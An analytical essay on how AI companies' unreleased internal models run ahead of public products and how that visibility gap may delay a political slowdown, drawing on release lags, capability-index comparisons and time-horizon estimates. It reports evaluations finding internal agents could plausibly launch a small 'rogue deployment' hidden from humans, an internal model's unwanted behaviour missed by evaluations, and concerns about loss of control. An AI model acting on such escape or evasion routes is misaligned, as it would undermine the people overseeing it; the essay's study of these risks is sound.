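# How hidden AI capability affects the timing of a political slowdown

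## The argument that hidden progress delays a political brake

Companies that build advanced AI systems generally use them in-house to write code and run experiments for weeks or months before anyone outside can try them. They release some models only in a weaker form, and a few not at all.

AI has also become a political issue, and several writers expect public opposition to slow its development eventually, through law, regulation or pressure on the companies. A backlash-driven slowdown is one caused by this opposition. If opposition responds to what people can see, and what they can see lags behind what exists, the slowdown may come later than the actual state of the technology would warrant. Frontier capability is what the most capable AI systems in existence can do, released or not. The visibility gap is the difference between frontier capability and what the public can use or knows about.

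### From training to public release

To train a model, a company runs very large amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. By 2025 a single frontier training run cost close to a billion dollars, according to Delaney and Acharya in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Staff learn a good deal about a model before it is finished. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) describes companies working with early training data on future models months in advance.

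The next stage is internal deployment, which Apollo Research (2025), a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that the system is by then doing useful work, which distinguishes this stage from development. The in-house version often has fewer restrictions than the one customers later get. Staff may use a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, and may let it read the company's private code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems.

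Some models go through a limited release, which gives access to selected outside organisations. One purpose is to let security firms use a strong model to find and patch software flaws before attackers have anything comparable, which is why Delaney and Acharya call the waiting period an "adaptation buffer".

With public release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. The public version may be weaker than the internal system because it is smaller, cheaper to run or restricted by safeguards. One way to make such a version is distillation, in which a company trains a small model to imitate a large one. A doctoral student interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies to keep their large base models to themselves and serve customers with distilled ones.

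The release lag is the time between a model's first internal deployment and its public release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition and was still months from release. The start of the lag can be hard to date because, as Kwon and Casper point out, companies adjust internal systems continuously, without the fixed versions that customers expect.

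### Triggers that AI progress sets off itself

Most forecasts of AI progress rest on technical quantities such as computing power, better algorithms and investment. If politics is included at all, it usually appears as an outside shock, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips. An endogenous trigger, by contrast, is a political response that AI progress itself sets off. Its date therefore depends on the forecast, and faster progress should bring it sooner.

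Klee's essay *AGI timelines ignore the social factor at their peril* is an early forecast of this type. It was an entry for a prize that the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic body, offered for arguments that might change its views. The fund put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by January 2043 at 20%, while Klee proposed 2%. Klee argues that intermediate systems will come before AGI, that one of them will have a widely publicised mishap, and that the regulation that follows will delay AGI by decades.

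Klee draws an analogy to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Nobody died, and 98% of the residents who had left were home within three weeks. Yet 200,000 people protested in New York that September, reactor construction worldwide peaked the same year, and the United States authorised no new reactors until 2012. The analogy shows that a backlash can be far larger than the physical damage that set it off. It does not provide a probability, and Klee admits to not understanding how anyone could attach an exact one to the question.

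*Homeostatic AI Progress*, an April 2025 essay by Leicht that responds in part to the AI 2027 scenario, describes a feedback loop rather than the single accident Klee describes. The faster companies deploy AI, the more they strain their own organisations, divert scarce chips from research to serving customers, and frighten people. Leicht compares the mechanisation of weaving, which was sudden and provoked violent uprisings, with that of farming, which was slow enough for institutions to adapt.

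Both accounts assume that the public comes into contact with the technology. People living near Three Mile Island had to leave their homes. Most of the mishaps Klee imagines involve widely used products, such as a school security system that keeps the doors locked during a shooting. An AI system that only a company's own researchers use has no customers or neighbours to harm or alarm, at least at first.

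### The argument in five premises

1. The best AI systems run ahead of what the public sees.
2. Political opposition to AI responds to what people see.
3. Accidents and misuse involving internal systems come to light less often than those involving public products.
4. The trigger for a backlash-driven slowdown therefore fires late relative to frontier capability.
5. Disclosure rules, meaning legal duties on developers to report capabilities, risks or incidents, would make it fire earlier.

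The fourth statement is an inference from the first three. The fifth is a prediction about policy, and someone could reject it and still accept the others.

The least controversial part of the argument is that companies' internal AI systems are ahead of the ones they release. People disagree more about whether the lead will grow. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Competition came up as a reason in 12 interviews, because a firm that sells a tool for speeding up AI research also sells it to its rivals. Computing power came up in ten, because chips that serve customers can't also run experiments. The sample was small and partly recruited by recommendation (182 researchers received invitations), so the reasons are more informative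 than the number of researchers who gave them.

However, a startup founder in the same study thought people overrate the chances of secrecy, because the companies must raise tens of billions of dollars and show investors growing revenue. Leicht similarly thinks companies are unlikely to break the feedback loop by developing models without deploying them, because investment on the necessary scale requires proof of widespread use. This is a good argument against total secrecy, but it is less convincing when a company can earn revenue from a weaker model while keeping the stronger one to itself.

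The evidence is mixed on whether opposition follows what people see. Axios reported that until September 2026 the backlash had centred on tangible concerns such as lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, which fits that idea. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. His warning drew 142 million views on X, and within two days members of Congress from both parties were calling for action. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others had been giving similar warnings for years with much less effect. Testimony can evidently substitute for direct experience of unreleased models, but it does not do so reliably.

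Secrecy can also become a news story. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November 2026 report by Mills, drew on more than two dozen sources and was entirely about systems that the public could not use.

Incident exposure is the extent to which accidents and misuse become known outside the company, and the argument here rests on who is watching. Once a product is on sale, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors look for its faults. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces no such signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. OpenAI, for example, chose the timing and wording when it disclosed in 2026 that one of its internal models had shown unwanted behaviour during limited, monitored use by staff, and that its existing evaluations had missed this behaviour.

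Whether hidden progress delays the brake depends on how perception of AI capability leads to political action. *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI*, a project of the 2026 AI Safety Camp, describes this process as a loop. Technical reality shapes perception, perception shapes the political response, and the response constrains the technology, with some loss and delay at every step. In a small companion model, capability levels off only if the gap between capability and the limits on it turns into new limits faster than capability accelerates. Below that threshold, growth stays exponential. Hidden progress might therefore postpone the brake, or weaken the response so much that it never catches up with capability. The modellers built in their own beliefs about cause and effect and had not yet tested how sensitive the results were, so the model is useful for understanding the structure of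 the process but offers little guidance on dates.

They conclude that transparency bills that look too mild to matter could be important if the bills shorten the government's response time, the interval between a trigger and the rule or company decision that slows development. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the relevant information into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, with some of it suitable for publication and some for confidential reports to regulators.

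The premise is about rules because voluntary openness can put a developer at a disadvantage. After Anthropic published unflattering findings about its model Claude Opus 4, Fortune (2025) wrote that other companies would probably disclose less to avoid a similar reaction. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the document describing a model's tests and risks. Legally requiring every developer to disclose would at least remove the advantage of keeping quiet.

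### What "the public cannot see it" can mean

The phrase covers three situations, and disclosure helps with only one of them directly.

People may hear about a system without being able to use it. In 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Anyone could read about the result, but nobody outside the company could query the model. If opposition grows out of daily contact with AI, reading such an announcement will not have the same effect.

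People may also not know that a system exists. In the January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR, a group that measures what AI models can do, objected to companies developing models in secret and announcing them only on release. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has raised a more extreme case, in which a company trains AGI in secret. A duty to report would directly address this secrecy.

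People may also ignore progress that is public, in which case more disclosure would do little to inform them. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, with record scores on several demanding tests. Lovely (2025), in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, found that many mainstream news sites did not mention it in the following weeks, while headlines elsewhere suggested that progress was slowing. The best score on a standard test of fixing real software faults had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year, but few people fix software faults for a living, and the chatbots that other people used still made silly mistakes. *The Perception Gap*, an essay on the reception of GPT-5, argues that a disappointing release persuades people that AI as a whole has stalled.

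It also matters who cannot see the dangers of internal models. Delaney and Acharya write that these dangers are invisible to "the public, policymakers, and third-party auditors", and these three groups do not always see the same things.

Officials can know more about AI capabilities than voters do. The researchers in the study by Field and colleagues generally took "internal" to mean withheld from the market, not necessarily from government. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, June 2026) reported that investors were alarmed by government-controlled delays to new models, and a government that can delay a model's release presumably knows the model exists. That knowledge could lead officials to impose a brake without any public backlash. But an official whose voters are unaware of a problem has little electoral reason to act on it, and may have reasons to keep it confidential.

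There are even fewer outside experts. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research have tested some models before release, and their warnings can reach officials without first changing public opinion. But METR has warned against relying on private tests by a few chosen organisations, and *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* lists poor whistleblower protection among the factors that could weaken this channel.

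### Who described the problem, and what worried them

The argument combines two lines of writing that began separately. One is about backlash and includes Klee's essay and Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, which took President Biden's executive order on AI in late 2023 as a sign that substantial regulation would probably come by default. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which shows that a political response can also be reversed.

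The other line of argument concerns secrecy and dates mostly from 2025. Lovely's article, published on 8 January, came closest to the one here. Lovely cited a common view that Washington would not mandate safeguards without a "warning shot", a galvanising incident or demonstration, but feared that none would come, or that nobody would heed it, before a system escaped human control. METR's essay, published nine days later, raised concerns about theft of models, misuse by employees and systems that pursue unintended goals, and about the public's right to know what risks it is running.

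In April 2025, Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the first long report devoted to internal deployment. It starts from the expectation that companies will use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else has them, and it describes governance of that stage as apparently absent. The main dangers it considers are loss of control over the systems and a concentration of power in the firms that own them. It addresses backlash only indirectly, by noting that rapid acceleration behind closed doors might give outsiders no visible warning.

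Delaney and Acharya popularised the phrase "hidden frontier" that August, chiefly out of concern for national security. They feared that China or Russia would steal or sabotage an internal model, and that corruption in a system used to train its successors would spread to them. They mention backlash only once, in a comparison with nuclear power, as something to avoid. They thought that adopting standards early and being more transparent with government would spare the industry the "crippling regulations" that might follow a disaster. By that reasoning, disclosure would make a backlash less likely, whereas according to the fifth premise it would bring one sooner.

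## How far internal systems run ahead of public ones

Companies rarely announce when their staff start using a new model, so outsiders usually have to reconstruct the release lag from leaks, later statements and published test results. The table below gives four of the better-documented cases. The dates for o3 come from a list of models kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The other three cases come from Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. (Buck Shlegeris drafted the post, and the estimates in it are Shlegeris's own.)

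| Model | Start of the count | End of the count | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | End of pretraining | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | First reports of the method, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | Public release, 16 April 2025 | About 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Internal deployment, early 2026 | Publication of test results | About 1 month, with no general release planned |

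These intervals start and end at different points, so they don't show that lags are getting shorter. For GPT-4, the count begins when OpenAI finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company still had to train the model to follow instructions, so staff probably had a finished version for less than seven months. For o1, the count begins with an earlier research project known as Q-star, and OpenAI may not have had anything as good as o1 in November 2023. The figure for o3 is, if anything, too low, because OpenAI had built the model before announcing it. Outsiders could soon read about Claude Mythos Preview, but most could not use it.

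### What an insider knows

Shlegeris also tried to estimate the overall advantage of working inside a frontier AI company. Shlegeris compared a job there, with all its private information, to a crystal ball that shows everything a person would otherwise learn some months later. Shlegeris thought the two would be equally useful to someone who wants AI to go well if the crystal ball looked about 2.5 months ahead, which was close to the median view of the company employees Shlegeris had asked.

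The researcher Shlegeris thinks the most important inside knowledge concerns safety training and how companies deal with faults in their models. Shlegeris thought employees no longer learned about capabilities much sooner than outsiders did, because companies were releasing models soon after training and testing them. Employees also know little about rival companies beyond gossip.

For the general public, however, the gap is probably longer than 2.5 months. Shlegeris compares an insider with a well-connected researcher who reads the published work, hears the rumours and talks to company staff all the time. Someone who knows AI only through a free chatbot is further behind.

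### Tests of the internal models

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how their staff used AI. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March and was not tied to any product launch, so METR could examine the models the companies had at the time, whether or not they meant to sell them.

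METR tested the internal agents on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. These projects included finding security flaws and making existing code run faster. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, agents recreated programs that would take a person weeks, using a different programming language and without seeing the original code. The agents did much worse when a task required strategic judgment, stealth or a good model of an opponent.

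METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission, but could not have made a large one robust against a determined effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially in the coming months. These findings became public on 19 May, two months after the testing ended, and by then the companies had probably moved on to newer models.

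A second investigation comes closer to measuring the gap. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, but the published version charts both kinds of model on one scale, the AECI. This is Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single number.

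The chart dates each internal model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used the chart to compare the best internal model with the best public one day by day, from late February to late September 2026. The internal model was ahead by about 5 points on average, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic rolled back its public model Fable.

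On Epoch AI's own index, 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months later. At that pace of roughly one point a month, a 5-point lead put Anthropic's staff about five months ahead of its customers. Epoch AI also found that in early 2026, models anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by 8 points and four months on average. That pace of two points a month would put Anthropic's staff only two and a half months ahead. Both conversions are rough, since a point on Anthropic's variant of the index may not equal a point on the original. Brinton's comparison also leaves out other companies, any of which may at times have offered the public something better than Anthropic did.

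Hidden models can also mislead outsiders about the speed of progress. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. That argument no longer works once the internal models are included. Someone who forecasts from public models alone may therefore underestimate both current capability and the rate of progress.

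Company employees have described a larger gap than these figures suggest, although less precisely. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had made public. Mills's sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Mills also reported debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal deployment only, and whether to train new ones at all.

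The sources were anonymous and gave no test scores, so it is hard to compare "far more powerful" with METR's 5 points. They may also have had newer models in mind, because Brinton's comparison stops in September. But some evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. These results show a large lead in mathematics, but they are weaker evidence of a lead in the kinds of work that most people would notice.

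### From months to capability

A lag of a few months means little without knowing how fast the technology is moving. One common measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Suppose that time horizons double every D months and that the public is L months behind. The internal horizon is then longer than the public one by a factor of

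2^(L/D)

If the best internal horizon doubles every D months and public systems lag internal ones by L months, the internal horizon is 2^(L/D) times the public one. This ratio depends only on the lag and the doubling time, not on how long the internal horizon is.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the group's 2026 update, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The next table shows what the two doubling times imply.

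| Release lag | Hidden factor if horizons double every 7 months | Hidden factor if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 10 months | 2.7 | 6.9 |

The best public models that Kinniment and colleagues tested had time horizons of up to 27 hours, or a little over three working days. If public models are four months behind internal ones, the best internal models would have time horizons of about 58 hours, or a little over seven working days.

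The visibility gap can therefore widen even if companies release their models as promptly as before. For a given lag, halving the doubling time squares the factor by which internal horizons exceed public ones. When horizons doubled every seven months, hiding one full doubling took a lag as long as GPT-4's, but now it takes only 3.6 months. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a four-month lag would hide a factor of 4.7. Shlegeris makes the same point about the estimated lag of 2.5 months, which represents far more information when progress is fast.

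ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time, D, changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The factor for a four-month lag depends only on D, and a 10% error in D would put it between 2.0 and 2.4. The 58-hour figure is much less certain because it also depends on the horizons.

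It is also debatable whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty for AI systems hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the usual assumption held up fairly well. Current models are well past 30 minutes, so the gains from each doubling may now be closer to equal, but the test has too few very long tasks to confirm this.

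A more serious objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI systems can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At a stricter standard of 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A constant exaggeration would cancel out of the ratio, just as H does. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. D is therefore longer for messy research work, and a given lag means a smaller gap between internal and public capability.

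Epoch AI similarly found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train on them. A factor of 2.2 is therefore plausible for software but too high for many other tasks.

The formula also assumes that the public eventually gets the same model that the company used internally. Often the public gets a weaker version, so the difference in capability is larger than the release delay suggests. For a model that is never released, L is undefined.

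### What widens the gap and what narrows it

One reason to hold a model back is that scarce chips may be worth more in research than in serving customers. A participant in the interview study by Field and colleagues suggested that $100,000 of computing could replace $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 days of agent work for every human working day, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices.

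A strong internal model can also give its owner a lead in research. Thibault Sottiaux, who heads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote in September 2026 that the company's Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Productivity had risen so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated the size of this advantage at Anthropic, starting from METR's finding that the pace of progress there had doubled. Progress depends on both better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power is growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and chips matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in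 algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models. Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower, and staff are not always good judges of their own productivity. But even a threefold speed-up would be a strong reason to keep a model in-house.

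Companies also worry that competitors will copy their models. In six of the interviews by Field and colleagues, participants expected companies to restrict access because others could reverse-engineer a public model or train their own on its answers. Shlegeris thinks developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have probably trained on such answers a good deal. If so, each release helps competitors catch up, and a company can avoid this by keeping its best model private.

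Finally, safety testing takes time. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. If such requirements apply only to release, they lengthen the lag while staff keep using the model. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic had also delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security, and a delay at that stage holds back internal systems as well as public ones.

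Some critics propose rules to remove the lag. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that a model be in public use for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor. Neither rule would force a company to release a model it did not need for research, but a company could no longer gain a research lead by holding one back.

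Companies also face pressure to release their models. Financial need came up in ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues, as often as scarce computing power did. A firm that holds back its best model may lose customers to one that doesn't. Participants also mentioned leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting, either of which would at least let the public know that a model exists. In seven interviews, researchers thought governments might step in to stop companies from keeping such systems to themselves, and one of these researchers expected an FBI raid.

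Open-weight models add to the commercial pressure. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two of them, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, at a fraction of the cost. Open-weight models are only about four months behind, so a company can't sell an ageing model for long before customers can get something as good for much less.

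This limits how old a company's public products can become, but not how far ahead its internal models can be. Epoch AI's four-month gap is between open-weight models and the best closed models on its index, nearly all of which are on sale. Open-weight models therefore trail the best internal models by four months plus the release lag. If Anthropic's staff were two and a half to five months ahead of customers, they were about six to nine months ahead of anyone who relied on open-weight models.

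The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues disagreed about whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public deployment, and six gave mixed answers. Some of those six thought it would vary by company, since Meta, for instance, had a tradition of publishing its models and OpenAI did not. Others expected companies to sell weaker versions and keep the full ones internal. The interviews predate all of the 2026 models, so they are more useful as a list of motives than as a forecast.

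### Why the gap might shrink before it grows

Shlegeris expects the gap between internal and public systems to change over time. When several companies are close together, each has to release quickly or lose customers, so the gap shrinks. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because it had a lead, which it has since lost. But if AI systems start to speed up their developer's research, one company may pull well ahead. It would then have less need to release anything, and its best systems would be worth more to it for research than as products. The public might get different and weaker models while the company's own progress accelerated.

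Some of what has happened since fits the later stage. METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, and Mills reported that people at two companies were discussing internal-only models. But it is not clear that any company has the secure lead Shlegeris had in mind. Both companies reportedly have much stronger models that they have not released, and each has to consider that the other might release first. Brinton's figures also cannot show whether the gap has widened, because they begin in February 2026.

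If Shlegeris is right about the sequence, the gap will be widest when AI is changing fastest. A two-month delay could then make much of an outside researcher's work irrelevant, and the public might have its say only after companies had made irreversible decisions.

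## What the public sees of the frontier

Most people judge AI by the products they can use. Some also read about results from models that only a company's staff can use, or hear that a company has built a model it considers too dangerous to sell. All of these sources are incomplete, and the omissions affect whether people become alarmed.

### How companies dilute their products

A diluted product is a public product that is weaker than its developer's internal system. Large models are expensive to run, so a company with hundreds of millions of users has a strong reason to serve most of them a smaller one. A small model distilled from a large one usually handles common tasks well and rare or difficult ones less well. Someone who mostly asks for recipes and help with emails may never notice the difference, and so never learn what the large model can do.

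People with free accounts often get the smaller model, or only a few answers a day from the better one. In August 2025, the month GPT-5 launched, Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* put ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that month that the share of free users using a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% before the launch to 7% just afterwards. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Nearly all free users were therefore judging AI by a model well behind the best one OpenAI sold.

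Paying customers can lose access too. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it included the model in paid subscriptions for only two weeks. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it could not predict demand, and that after the two weeks subscribers would have to pay by use until it had enough computing capacity.

Safeguards dilute a product in a different way, because they leave the full model in place behind them. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the only difference is that Mythos has looser safeguards.

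Anthropic described the mechanism in most detail for the first such pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screen each request to Fable for signs of misuse. If one flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect to Fable directly get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair lists four triggers for the classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to distil the model, and the development of frontier AI.

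Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. In cybersecurity, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing code to exploit software flaws, while Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8. So the public gets nearly the full model's capability for most work, but only an older model's for hacking, biology and building AI. These are some of the abilities most likely to frighten people, so the safeguards remove much of what might provoke a backlash while leaving the product nearly as useful. Some of the resulting calm is justified because Fable customers are less able to do harm, but the unrestricted model still exists and its owner can use it.

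Even professional testers had trouble measuring what Fable 5 could do because of its safeguards, according to reports collected in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Vals AI, a firm that tests models on economically useful tasks, found that Fable 5 refused almost every question about biology or cybersecurity. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Counting refusals as failures moved it from second place to 94th. On the firm's overall index, the choice of method changed the score by only about a fifth of a percentage point.

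Neither GPQA score measures the model behind the safeguards. Opus 4.8 supplied some of the answers in the first, and the second includes questions that Fable 5 never attempted. Outsiders could not run the tests on Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it publicly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, did not run its verified tests on Fable 5, because Anthropic insisted on keeping every prompt for 30 days and the foundation wanted to keep its questions secret.

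### GPT-5 and the belief that progress had stalled

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman had promised that even free users would get the equivalent of Ph.D.-level intelligence, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), but users soon complained that the model struggled with basic tasks. GPT-5 was a group of models with a router that chose which one answered each question, and at first the router did not work properly. OpenAI had also removed older models that people relied on. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports complaints about broken workflows and a hidden model picker. Other users disliked the new model's colder manner. OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o, and Altman admitted botching the launch, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*.

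Many of these complaints were about the service, but commentators drew conclusions about AI as a whole. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, saw a plateau, and the AI critic Gary Marcus saw diminishing returns. A Bloomberg Government opinion article was titled *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*.

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, argued the day after the launch that these conclusions did not follow. GPT-3 had used about 100 times as much computing power in pretraining as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 100 times as much as GPT-3. Rohan Pandey, who had worked on GPT-5, confirmed that it was not a similar increase over GPT-4. Altman wrote that OpenAI had mainly aimed for usefulness and a low price. Even so, GPT-5 set a record on METR's software tasks, with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called it somewhat above the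 trend. People had expected a much bigger model because of the name, and when they got a cheap one they concluded that making models bigger no longer improved them.

Two days after GPT-5's launch, David Sacks, the White House special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the argument. Sacks wrote that pessimists had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. He said that the leading models were instead getting similar test scores and that companies kept overtaking one another. The following week, Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued that the worst result of the launch might be a false sense of security among people like Sacks. It also predicted that policymakers would pick up the story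 of a slowdown and feel less urgency about preparing for advanced AI.

The launch probably gave officials a new reason for an opinion they already held, rather than changing Sacks's mind. His post was about competition between companies, and it acknowledged strong improvement in the models. He also wrote that the situation could change, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). The Trump administration was not worried about AI even before GPT-5. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

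A more important weakness of the argument here is that a take-off would begin in one company's internal models, so similar scores among the models on sale are only weak evidence that a take-off has not started.

People can also make the opposite mistake. The LessWrong essay *GPT-5* called that model's launch a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment", after the Chinese company whose r1 model had caused an overreaction earlier in 2025. The essay argues that in both cases people in Washington risked judging the whole field by one product.

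ChatGPT had the opposite effect to GPT-5 and shocked the public when OpenAI released it in November 2022. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series. Software developers had been able to pay for similar models for months, but few other people had ever talked to one. OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a free chat service, and it had an estimated 100 million users about two months later. By then OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4, a better model.

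ChatGPT gave most of its users their first conversation with a capable AI system, whereas people who tried GPT-5 compared it with chatbots they used every day. How strongly the public reacts evidently depends on both what the best model can do and how many people notice a change from what they are used to.

Altman similarly argued to Congress in May 2023 that people and institutions adjust better when they have firsthand experience of AI. Transformer agrees that giving people this experience had largely worked, and credits the releases of GPT-4, o1 and o3 with changing the debate about regulation. If that is right, holding back a model also delays the political adjustment its release would have caused.

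### Results from models that outsiders cannot use

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it was holding back a model that had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. OpenAI had announced the result on 19 July, less than three weeks earlier. The result was easy to discount because outsiders could not give the model their own problems. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued that the year's questions had been fairly easy, so people should not change their views much. The medal did little to prevent the widespread view, when GPT-5 came out, that AI had slowed down.

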